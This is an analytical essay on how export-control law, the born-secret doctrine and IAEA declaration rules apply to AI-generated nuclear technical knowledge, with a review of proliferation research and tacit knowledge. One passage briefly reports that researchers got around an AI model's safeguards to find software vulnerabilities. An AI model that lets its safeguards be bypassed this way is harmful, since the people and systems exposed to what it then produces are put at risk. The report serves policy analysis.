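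Under the Canadian test, an engineer who uploads a controlled reactor drawing to an AI assistant hosted abroad may have transferred the drawing, whatever the assistant does with it. The test is less useful for the model's own output, because it concerns technology that a person has sent and stored, and an answer the model has not yet written is not stored anywhere.

At their July 2025 plenary in Cape Town, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed a paper on controlling intangible transfers, such as those made by email, download or conversation. The group's *Good Practices* page describes the paper as an overview of practical measures for limiting unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology. Like the guidelines, the paper is not binding.

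### Who the exporter is

When an engineer emails a drawing abroad, the exporter is the engineer or the employer. At least three parties could be the exporter of a drawing that an AI model generates: the company that developed the model, the company that hosts it, and the user who requested the drawing.

Commerce's rules define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. Just Security concludes that for a closed model the best candidate is the company that developed and deployed it, because the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. It makes little sense to call a foreign user the exporter, since that person is the recipient. Civil liability under the military and dual-use rules does not depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model.

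This argument is persuasive when one company does everything. It is less clear when a cloud provider hosts another firm's model, or when a utility connects a model to its own files and gives its foreign staff access. In the utility's case, the model's developer may never see the files or the answers, and the utility looks much more like the exporter. A US user who emails an answer abroad is plainly an exporter too.

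The harder problem is that the responsible company may not know an export has happened. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, but a chatbot answers in seconds. The result can also depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. According to a Just Security article, developers can't classify each answer reliably, can't block every controlled field without making their models much less useful, and may break the law if they do neither. The article recommends that the government set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest.

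Nuclear rules suit that approach better than most. For ordinary reactor technology, a US company needs to know whether the user's country is on the approved list. For enrichment and reprocessing technology, it only needs to know whether the user is foreign. It could also withhold enrichment and reprocessing information from everyone, and most reactor engineers would lose little.

A separate rule applies when the company knows what a user is doing. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, notes that Commerce's rules bar US persons, including companies, from supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction, even when everything involved is uncontrolled. A developer that discovered a customer's weapons programme therefore could not defend itself by showing that each answer came from a textbook.

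### Models that anyone can download

Most of this reasoning assumes that a company hosts the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds, people can run it on their own computers. A user in another country who asks such a model for a design receives nothing from the United States at that moment, so there is no transfer to license and no company that could refuse the request.

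The developer exported only the weights. These might be controlled technology if the developer had trained the model on restricted enrichment records and the model could reproduce them. The lists include "models" among the forms that technical data can take, but the word is poor evidence that they cover AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the same word in Commerce's definition dates to at least 1996. If the model were trained on ordinary public text, it would be difficult to identify a listed item that the weights were required for.

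The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled some weights directly, but the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule deals with foreign companies that rent computing power by restricting chip exports to the data centres that serve them, which avoids the question of whether using a computer remotely is an export.

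### The June 2026 order on two Claude models

The US government took a more direct approach on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9, with different safeguards on the same underlying model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

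The order had nothing to do with nuclear technology. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department removed the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

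The order controlled models, not outputs. Mayer Brown points out that it did not identify any listed item whose development, production or use required the models. It relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible, but Mayer Brown considered it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, and noted that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

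Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the objection. A user of a hosted model gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code, so it is a stretch to say that the company has released the model. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training on them. The essay answers that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under Commerce's rules.

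The same essay credits Rozenshtein with the theory that each answer might be controlled technology. That would avoid the dispute over access, because the user receives the answer. But the government did not rely on this theory in its letter, and no court has ruled on it. The one customer known to have sued, a legal technology company, dropped its case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

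The same model can give answers that contain sensitive nuclear technology and answers that don't. A similar order about nuclear capability that restricted the whole model to keep enrichment knowledge from foreigners would therefore also stop them from using it for questions about pump vibrations. The order would also do nothing about a US user who already had a sensitive answer.

### Knowledge that is secret from the start

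Export controls apply when information goes to a foreign person or country. US law also restricts a category called Restricted Data, whether or not anyone sends it anywhere. The Atomic Energy Act defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. This information is secret as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine.

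Taken literally, the definition would make every power-reactor design secret. Engineers can publish on reactors because the government has declassified most information about them, along with much of the chemistry of reprocessing. Important parts of enrichment and weapons design remain secret.

The definition has no exception for private work or for machines. An American who obtained details of an enrichment technology from a model running on a home computer would not have exported anything but might still possess Restricted Data. Under the Act, however, a person who discloses Restricted Data commits a crime only if they intend the disclosure to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or have reason to believe it will. A company that has never seen its model's answer may have no such intent or reason.

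#### The *Progressive* case

The government tested the doctrine against a private author in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist without a security clearance. He had worked from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and that even public facts could become secret when someone combined them in a dangerous way.

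Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He found that the article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources, so his decision rested on more than the argument about combining public facts. He also thought that wrongly allowing publication could do irreversible harm, while wrongly delaying it would mainly restrict the magazine's freedom. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, the appeals court dismissed it without deciding the main issues, and the magazine printed the article.

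The case established only that one trial judge was willing to temporarily block publication of privately developed nuclear information. It did not settle whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional when the government uses it against private citizens, or whether a combination of public facts can be secret. The second question now matters much more in practice, because a model can combine many documents in minutes, while Morland spent months on his article.

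Courts are generally very reluctant to let a government block publication in advance, and they would readily treat a scientist's paper as protected speech even if AI had helped to write it. It is an open question whether a model's answer to a private question is protected, so the government might find it easier to defend a rule restricting the answers a company's model gives its users than one restricting what those users publish.

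The case ended after someone else reached similar conclusions, which made an injunction against one magazine useless. An order against one AI company will have the same weakness if other companies' models can produce the same answer.

#### The SILEX process

SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, is the more direct precedent for sensitive technology. A private Australian company, Silex Systems, developed it in the 1990s and found an American partner to help fund the work. In 1999 the United States and Australia signed an agreement to cooperate on the technology. In 2001 the Department of Energy determined that certain information about the process was Restricted Data, and Australia protected it under its own law.

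So the department was prepared to classify enrichment knowledge that no government had created and that originated abroad. It would presumably do the same with an enrichment method that an AI system had devised for a private company.

But Silex Systems cooperated. It wanted to sell its process in the United States and needed both governments' approval, so it had good reasons to accept secrecy and none to go to court. The case is therefore little evidence of what would happen if an inventor refused, or worked in a country without such an agreement. The authorities also knew what they were classifying, because the company was working with them. If a model produces something similar in a private conversation, officials may never hear of it, and the user may not recognise that it is secret.

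### Declaring research to the IAEA

The Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, requires states to declare certain research even when it uses no nuclear material. This could include work done entirely on computers. A declaration gives a general description of the project and its location. Declaring a project does not oblige the state to hand over the results or stop the work.

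The protocol makes its own distinction between sensitive and ordinary technology. A state must declare research on developing fuel-cycle processes or systems, including reactors, if it funds, authorises or controls the work. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research, but only if the research specifically relates to enrichment, reprocessing, or processing waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. The state therefore need not report a private company's AI project on reactor fuel, but it should report one on a new enrichment process.

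Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt, so whether a project must be declared depends largely on whether it aims to develop a process. A physicist who uses AI to study how molecules absorb light probably has nothing to declare, but a team that uses the same model to work out a practical way of separating uranium isotopes probably does, even before it has bought any equipment.

AI also makes it harder to determine where research takes place. The duty to declare state research covers work "carried out anywhere", so a government can't avoid it by renting computers abroad. The duty to declare private research covers only work inside the state. If a small firm's engineers are in one country and their AI agents run in another, each government could think the other should report the project, or neither might know about it. The engineers' location is the more sensible choice, because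 they direct the work from there and an inspector could question them there.

### Three hypothetical outputs

A US utility asks a model to rearrange the fuel in one of its licensed reactors, and the new layout saves money. The new layout is specific information about a listed item, so it is controlled technology unless an exemption applies. The original layout may be public, but the improvement is new. A university team that was free to publish the work could probably use the US research exemption, but not the NSG's narrower one.

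If the utility shares the layout only with its American staff, there is no export. It can send the layout to a partner in an approved country under general authorization, but needs specific authorization for other countries. The utility is the exporter in both cases, because it chose to send the file. If a foreign utility had asked a US-hosted model the same question, the host would be the most likely exporter. Restricted Data is not a concern for an ordinary power reactor. Existing law handles this case reasonably well, provided somebody notices that the answer is controlled.

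A student abroad might ask an AI system to summarize twenty published articles on the fuel cycle. If the summary is faithful, it contains only information that is already available, so it should be exempt even if some of the articles concern enrichment. The lists control information regardless of how it is worded, so new wording doesn't change this.

The answer changes if the model does more than summarise. It might work out which of two conflicting papers is right and fill in a value that both left out. That value is new information, and the exemption for public information may not cover it if it is specific enough to help someone build a listed item. The host can't easily tell whether a summary adds new information, though a reader could check one that cited a source for every claim. For subjects close to weapons or enrichment, the government could also repeat its 1979 argument that the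 collection is secret even if its parts are public. No appeals court has ruled on that argument.

**Original work on a separation process.** A researcher uses an AI model to develop a new way of separating isotopes, in enough detail to guide the design of a plant. If the process is for uranium, this is sensitive nuclear technology, and sharing it with a foreign colleague, even one in the next office, would need the Secretary of Energy's approval. The same is true if the researcher wants to separate a medical isotope but the process could also be used for uranium. The work is original, but it isn't basic research because its aim is practical.

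Work on uranium enrichment may also be Restricted Data. After SILEX, a researcher in the United States would be wise to ask the Department of Energy before publishing or even emailing the results. The government should consider whether it has to declare the project to the IAEA.

Responsibility is fairly clear when the researcher is in the United States, because she chose the problem, read the answers and decided whom to tell. If she is abroad and the model is in the United States, she is only the recipient under US export law. The model's host would be the exporter of the sensitive nuclear technology, even though none of its employees had read it.

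## Whether civil reactor knowledge has led to weapons programmes

Governments control ordinary reactor technology less strictly than enrichment and reprocessing because they assume it does less to help a weapons programme. Political scientists have tested that assumption against the historical record and reached different conclusions. Only nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, so one or two countries can change a statistical result. Researchers also define civil nuclear help differently, and it can mean anything from a student exchange to a reprocessing plant.

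### The main statistical studies

The broadest warning comes from *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which draws on more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state promised another nuclear technology, material or know-how for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann found that states that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a weapon, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that governments usually consider innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors.

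In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked only at "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defined as helping a state design or build weapons, supplying it with significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helping it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. He left out scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services and reactors, so his definition draws much the same line as the control lists. He identified twelve recipients up to 2000, three of which (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired nuclear weapons by then.

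Kroenig used a hazard model to estimate how sensitive assistance changes the chance that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. After he accounted for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several political factors, such assistance raised that chance by 711 percent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it raised the chance by 338 percent.

He also tested whether foreign help with building a research or power reactor had the same effect, and found that it did not. States that had received such help were less likely to acquire weapons, though the difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the model. Kroenig suggested that some countries may have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain and given up the option of weapons in return for civil technology.

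Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked the narrower question of whether states that build power reactors go on to seek weapons. Between 1954 and 2000, states with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, compared with 0.20 percent for other states. The difference is based on few cases, about four new programmes among states with reactors and eleven among the others.

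Most of the difference disappeared once Miller accounted for wealth and industrial capacity. He then estimated that an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. If a state's chance of starting a weapons programme were 0.20 percent a year, that increase would bring it to about 0.28 percent. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. When Miller counted only reactors already in operation, states with them started weapons programmes slightly less often than states without them.

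He also checked whether an energy programme helped states finish a weapon once they had decided to seek one. Four of the nine states with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. This comparison depends heavily on how North Korea is classified, because an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there but never finished it. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme changes the success rates to 50 percent for states with one and 28.5 percent for states without.

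| | Fuhrmann | Kroenig | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he measured | Civil cooperation agreements of all kinds | Help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, or supply of weapons-grade material | Power reactors running or under construction |
| Outcome | Starting a weapons programme and acquiring weapons | Acquiring weapons | Starting a weapons programme, and acquiring weapons once a state had one |
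| Result | Higher risk of both | Much higher risk, but not from reactor help | No clear effect on either |

### How definitions change the results

Kroenig and three other researchers responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Much of the difference between Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's results comes from which kinds of assistance each counted. India is the clearest example. Its 1974 test relied on the Canadian-supplied reactor, and Fuhrmann uses it as a case study of civil help leading to a weapon. Kroenig does not list India as a recipient of sensitive assistance, because the foreign help was with the reactor and not the reprocessing.

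Miller objects that an agreement is a poor measure of a nuclear energy programme. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Signing may therefore show a government's interest in nuclear technology rather than that it received much of it.

But Miller's measure leaves out research reactors, including the one India used. He excludes them because current policy debates are about power plants and because many countries have only a research reactor. He also thinks that testing nuclear know-how in general would be "close to tautological", since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without some of it. His result is therefore good evidence about whether Egypt or Turkey should be allowed a power station, but weaker evidence about design knowledge, which a state can have without building anything. The agreements Fuhrmann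 studied are more relevant to design knowledge, though they also cover equipment and material.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a weapons programme. Miller uses a list that separates "exploring" nuclear weapons, meaning that a government seriously considered them, from "pursuing" them, which requires a step such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. Argentina is the only state on the list that operated a power reactor before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted them. Iran had started building a reactor at Bushehr, but the war with Iraq had halted construction by the time Iran's weapons programme began.

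Yugoslavia shows how much these decisions matter. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that the country received three research reactors and reprocessing technology from abroad, and that all four datasets then available recorded at least fifteen years of nuclear weapons activity there. Its nuclear programme eventually collapsed. Miller lists Yugoslavia as having explored weapons but never pursued them, and Kroenig omits it from his list of recipients. Including it would give Kroenig another state that received sensitive help and never built a weapon.

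### Whether the help or the ambition came first

A state that has already decided to build a weapon has good reason to look for foreign help, so an association between help and weapons doesn't show that the help led to the weapons. Pakistan, for example, launched its weapons programme in January 1972, according to Miller, and Kroenig dates the first sensitive assistance it received to 1974.

Kroenig's figure for states that already had weapons programmes partly deals with this, because all of them wanted weapons to some degree. He also compared recipients with non-recipients that resembled them in wealth, rivalries, alliances and other respects, and found an even larger effect, more than 1,200 percent. Neither method can measure how determined a government was. A very determined government would probably both search harder for a supplier and spend more on its own engineers.

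Kroenig's evidence also rests on only three states, China, Israel and Pakistan, that received help and then acquired weapons. The result holds if he removes any one of them from the data, but it is no longer statistically significant if he removes any two. He points out that this is unsurprising, because only one such state is then left. With so few cases, the "711 percent" figure is far less precise than it sounds.

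Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010), in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, reran Kroenig's analysis with a broader measure of national capability. With that measure, sensitive assistance had little effect on whether a state acquired weapons. Hymans describes a separate analysis by Philipp Bleek that supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann. In some of Bleek's models, states that received civil assistance were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that assistance could have this effect and suspected that his models had left out a factor.

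Suppliers prefer to sell reactors to governments they trust, which would make reactor help look safer than it is. This may partly explain Kroenig's negative result for reactors, and it is a reason not to conclude that exporting reactors prevents proliferation.

The evidence supports treating enrichment and reprocessing more strictly than reactors, mainly because those plants can produce weapons-usable material. The statistics strengthen that case less than the size of Kroenig's estimate suggests. They also give little support to the idea that power reactors commonly lead to weapons programmes, although there are too few cases to rule out a modest effect.

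### How foreign help can slow a programme

Most of this research assumes that recipients get whatever suppliers give. Hymans calls this the "give-get" model and thinks it is wrong. Developing countries often lack the organisation to do more than run a plant somebody else built, and suppliers often can't or won't pass on the practical skill that makes a technology work.

Montgomery goes further in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that outside help can delay a weapons programme. The states that seek help are often least able to use it. They may commit to a design that does not suit their industry, and then depend on foreign suppliers for parts they cannot make. His main example is the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who took enrichment plans from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan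 gave up a simpler design for the stolen one, which took an estimated six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown programmes.

The network's customers also used the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, which later gave up its programme. North Korea did better by choosing a superior design and learning to make the parts itself, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help contributed little to it.

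Montgomery explains why a design may be worth less to its recipient than to its owner, but does not show that help usually does a weapons programme more harm than good. Pakistan eventually built nuclear weapons, and nobody can be sure how quickly it would have done so with its original design.

Hymans adds a political reason for failure. Civil cooperation gives scientists foreign colleagues, a reputation and the prospect of a job abroad. Secret weapons work threatens all three, because scientists cannot publish it and many peers disapprove of it. Some will leave, and others will feel secure enough to complain. If managers respond by encouraging staff to inform on one another, they damage the trust a large technical project needs.

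Hymans tests this on Yugoslavia because it should have been a difficult case for his theory. The country was politically stable, was industrialising quickly, and received generous nuclear help from suppliers who then attached few conditions. Yet its scientists' international ties made them more likely to object or leave, which hastened the programme's collapse. He expects the effect to be strongest in badly managed programmes in developing countries, and weak in countries as large as China and India, which can lose many scientists and still have enough.

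### Why energy programmes attract restraint

Miller accepts that an energy programme makes it technically easier to build a weapon, but he thinks it also creates political obstacles that roughly cancel out the advantage. One obstacle is scrutiny. Buying a power reactor involves foreign companies, large visible sites and usually inspectors, all of which make a country's nuclear work easier for intelligence agencies to monitor.

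States without nuclear energy programmes have sometimes hidden their weapons work better than states with them. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq's chances of getting a weapon in the 1990s depended critically on a foreign reactor. But Iraq was working on enrichment, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon. By 1989, when US officials became convinced that North Korea was seeking weapons, it had secretly built a reactor and begun building a reprocessing plant.

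The other obstacle is dependence on foreign fuel. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had operating nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Most of the others could lose their fuel supply if suppliers imposed sanctions. This pressure has limits, as Iran continued to enrich uranium through years of sanctions while Russia supplied the fuel for its Bushehr reactor.

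The Energy for Growth Hub argues that most states that wanted nuclear weapons built military programmes instead of misusing civil ones. Miller's findings broadly support this, and advocates of reactor exports could cite them. Of the 17 states Miller lists as having sought weapons after 1954, seven had no energy programme at the time and five others started theirs only after they had begun seeking weapons.

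But Miller attributes this record largely to governments that feared the link between energy and weapons and worked to weaken it. Allison and Herzog (2025) likewise credit a robust nonproliferation regime with containing the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, the record shows that reactor exports have been fairly safe under controls, and it gives little support for relaxing those controls.

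### States that could build weapons but don't

A state has "nuclear latency" if it could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so. Researchers often measure it by whether the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants. Japan has both, and there are enrichment plants in Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands.

Nine of the recipients on Kroenig's list had not acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, when his data end. North Korea has since acquired them, but Algeria, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Japan, Libya and Taiwan still have none. They stopped for different reasons. Libya stopped as part of a deal, and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States. Montgomery thinks that Japan, Brazil and several others had no strong motive to continue.

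Latency may deter rivals from threatening a state, since the state could respond by building a weapon. Some preliminary statistical evidence suggests that states with these plants are targeted less often in military disputes. A government could therefore want sensitive technology for security reasons without intending to build a weapon. This makes it hard to judge a state's intentions from its plants, and harder still from its research or design files.

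### Which channels AI could affect

A reactor programme could help a weapons programme through trained people, institutions, cover for purchases, nuclear material or design information. The statistical studies mostly measure several of these routes together. AI-generated design knowledge would affect some routes much more than others.

Reactor programmes teach nuclear physics and engineering, and some of the people they train could move to weapons work. An AI system can do part of what a teacher or foreign adviser does, such as explaining a method or checking a calculation, but it cannot give someone years of experience running a plant.

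Learning from an AI model also does not create the foreign ties that Hymans thinks hold weapons programmes back. An engineer who learns this way at home does not gain colleagues abroad, an international reputation or a job offer. AI could therefore provide some of the technical benefit of foreign training without the political restraint that used to come with it.

**Institutions.** A nuclear energy agency has a budget, laboratories and influence, and its leaders may lobby for a weapons programme to gain more of all three. Design files cannot give a country such an agency. AI could indirectly lead to more of these agencies if it made reactors cheap enough for many more countries to build, but each of those countries would have the kind of visible programme that attracts scrutiny.

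A civil nuclear programme can provide cover for buying sensitive technology. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought reprocessing or enrichment technology from abroad and publicly justified it by their energy programmes. According to Miller, the United States at least partly succeeded in every case in blocking the exports or tightening the safeguards. A detailed AI-generated reactor plan might make a suspicious order look more plausible, but suppliers can check whether the buyer is building the reactor. Enrichment and reprocessing are also hard to justify economically for a small energy programme, even one with good reactor designs.

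Reactors make plutonium, and in the 1950s and 1960s supplier states also exported sizeable quantities of weapons-grade uranium as fuel for research reactors. AI produces neither material. A state that used it to design a plutonium-producing reactor would still have to build the reactor and a reprocessing plant.

**Design information** is the channel that AI output affects most directly. Kroenig argues that recipients of sensitive assistance save time because they can copy a design that has already worked elsewhere and avoid much of the trial and error. An AI-generated design for a new plant has no such record, so its user would still have to find out whether it works. A reactor design also leaves out enrichment and reprocessing, where Kroenig found that foreign help mattered.

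No study has isolated the effect of drawings and data. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Chinese technicians helped Pakistan with an enrichment plant and stayed until it was fully operational. Kroenig estimated the effect of packages like these, so it would be a mistake to apply his estimate to a set of files.

Miller's result is also less reassuring about design knowledge from an AI system, because the restraints he describes depend on a state buying reactors and fuel from abroad. A state that obtains only design knowledge places no orders, opens no site to inspectors and has no fuel supply to lose. Intelligence agencies would have little to notice until the state began to buy equipment or build something.

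## What tacit knowledge has limited in past nuclear programmes

A state that has only design files still has to turn them into something that works. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow. The head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, had to explain why he needed so many, and ended up needing many times that number. The project took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken without a design to copy.

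Scholars often attribute such delays to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people never fully write down. If they are right, a set of files is much less useful than it looks. But nobody can measure tacit knowledge directly, so it is easy to blame a lack of it for any delay.

### What people know but cannot write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that Polanyi had a political reason for saying so. He opposed state planning of science, and governments could not sensibly direct research if only researchers could possess the knowledge it depends on.

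Later scholars used the idea of tacit knowledge without its politics. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that competence spreads more slowly than published results because tacit knowledge passes from person to person. Competence can also disappear if people stop practising.

In the 1930s a group at Berkeley published many papers on its cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories found they needed somebody who had already built one. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

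People use "tacit knowledge" to mean at least four things, some much easier to pass on than others. The most familiar is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle, which most people can do but could not teach a beginner through written instructions. Machinists and technicians in a nuclear programme have this kind of skill, and new workers acquire it by practising, preferably beside someone who can already do the job.

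Judgment about what matters is a mental skill. Experienced engineers know which oddities in a test result to investigate and which to ignore. They can write down some of their reasons, but they often recognise a problem before they can explain it.

Some knowledge is spread across an organization, so no single employee has all of it. One team knows how a part behaves, another knows how to inspect it, and a manager knows which of them to call. Hiring one person from the organization therefore provides only a fraction of its capability.

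Finally, some knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down. A designer may have left the reason for a choice off a drawing because every colleague knew it. One conversation or a better manual would be enough to pass it on.

The boundary also moves as people build skills into equipment. When biologists first copied DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory depended on one technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train staff to use it. Evidence from the 1940s therefore cannot show how much skill the same job would require today.

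### What weapons designers told two sociologists

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published the best-known study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons work in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, including designers and computer specialists, and discussed only unclassified matters.

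By then the laboratories had spent decades making their knowledge explicit. Their computer programs ran to between 100,000 and a million lines of code. The designers still insisted that the programs were approximations and that knowing when to trust them took judgment. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and given up because the subject was "too dynamic".

New designers learned by working with senior ones, who reviewed their proposals. The interviewees estimated that a newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

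These people had an interest in saying that their judgment was irreplaceable. A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and many of them opposed it, arguing that only tests kept their judgment sound. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this possible bias seriously. They found that the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgment was essential, and that the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough.

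A more serious limit of the interviews is that almost everyone interviewed had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a state's first weapon need not be like that. The interviews are good evidence about maintaining or improving a sophisticated arsenal, but much weaker evidence about whether a newcomer could manage a crude design.

### States that had the information and still had to rediscover it

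MacKenzie and Spinardi used historical evidence to consider newcomers. Even the first programme underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

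The British programme took five years, although Britain should have found copying easier than the Soviet Union did. More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946. British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for all atomic research, including reactors. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

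Members of the British mission had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, but not all. They could describe the finished bomb well but often did not know how to make its parts. The British also changed the design as they went, so the bomb they tested was not the copy they had set out to build.

American officials have said that Pakistan, too, needed several years to make use of a design it received from China, even though the design had already worked in a test. One official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

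These histories fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Each state had to produce its own nuclear material while it worked on the weapon, so it is impossible to say how long the weapon would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The Soviet Union was also rebuilding after a devastating war, and British government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. Some of the knowledge the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

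A stronger comparison comes from inside the United States. The Livermore laboratory opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two weapon tests failed and it did not have a successful one until 1955. Dennis treats this as a clear demonstration that information was not enough, but Livermore was deliberately trying something new instead of copying Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests by other countries all appear to have worked. If designers needed years of hands-on judgment to succeed, more first tests should have failed.

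### Whether nuclear weapons could be forgotten

If some of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent them, even if it had kept all the documents. They made the case to the general public in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge and the loss of materials and institutions among the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

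No country has tested this. The closest the interviews come to evidence is their account of a three-year pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958. Designers remembered relying more on their computer programs as the pause went on, and trusting the programs more as senior colleagues left. This suggests that judgment can start to fade quickly, but it doesn't show how long judgment would take to recover.

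The sociologists gave three reasons for caution about their own claim. A later team would know that the task was possible, which the first team did not. It could draw on skills maintained in civil nuclear power and conventional military work. It might also find a cruder route than the large past programmes took. They therefore showed that rebuilding would take time, and "uninvention" is too strong a word for that.

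### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible nuclear weapon design from open publications. The laboratory wanted to find out what a country could do without secret information, because officials worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would be next to get the bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates in physics.

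According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the managers tried hard to stop knowledge from leaking to the team. The physicists could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They had security clearances only because anything they designed would be secret from the moment they wrote it down.

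They finished in 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged the design credible. The conclusion was that a government with limited resources could do the same.

This is a problem for the view that weapon design depends on long apprenticeship. The three had no experienced designer to learn from and used a 1960s library. Judgment still mattered, but they evidently developed enough on their own, in much less than the ten years that MacKenzie and Spinardi heard about.

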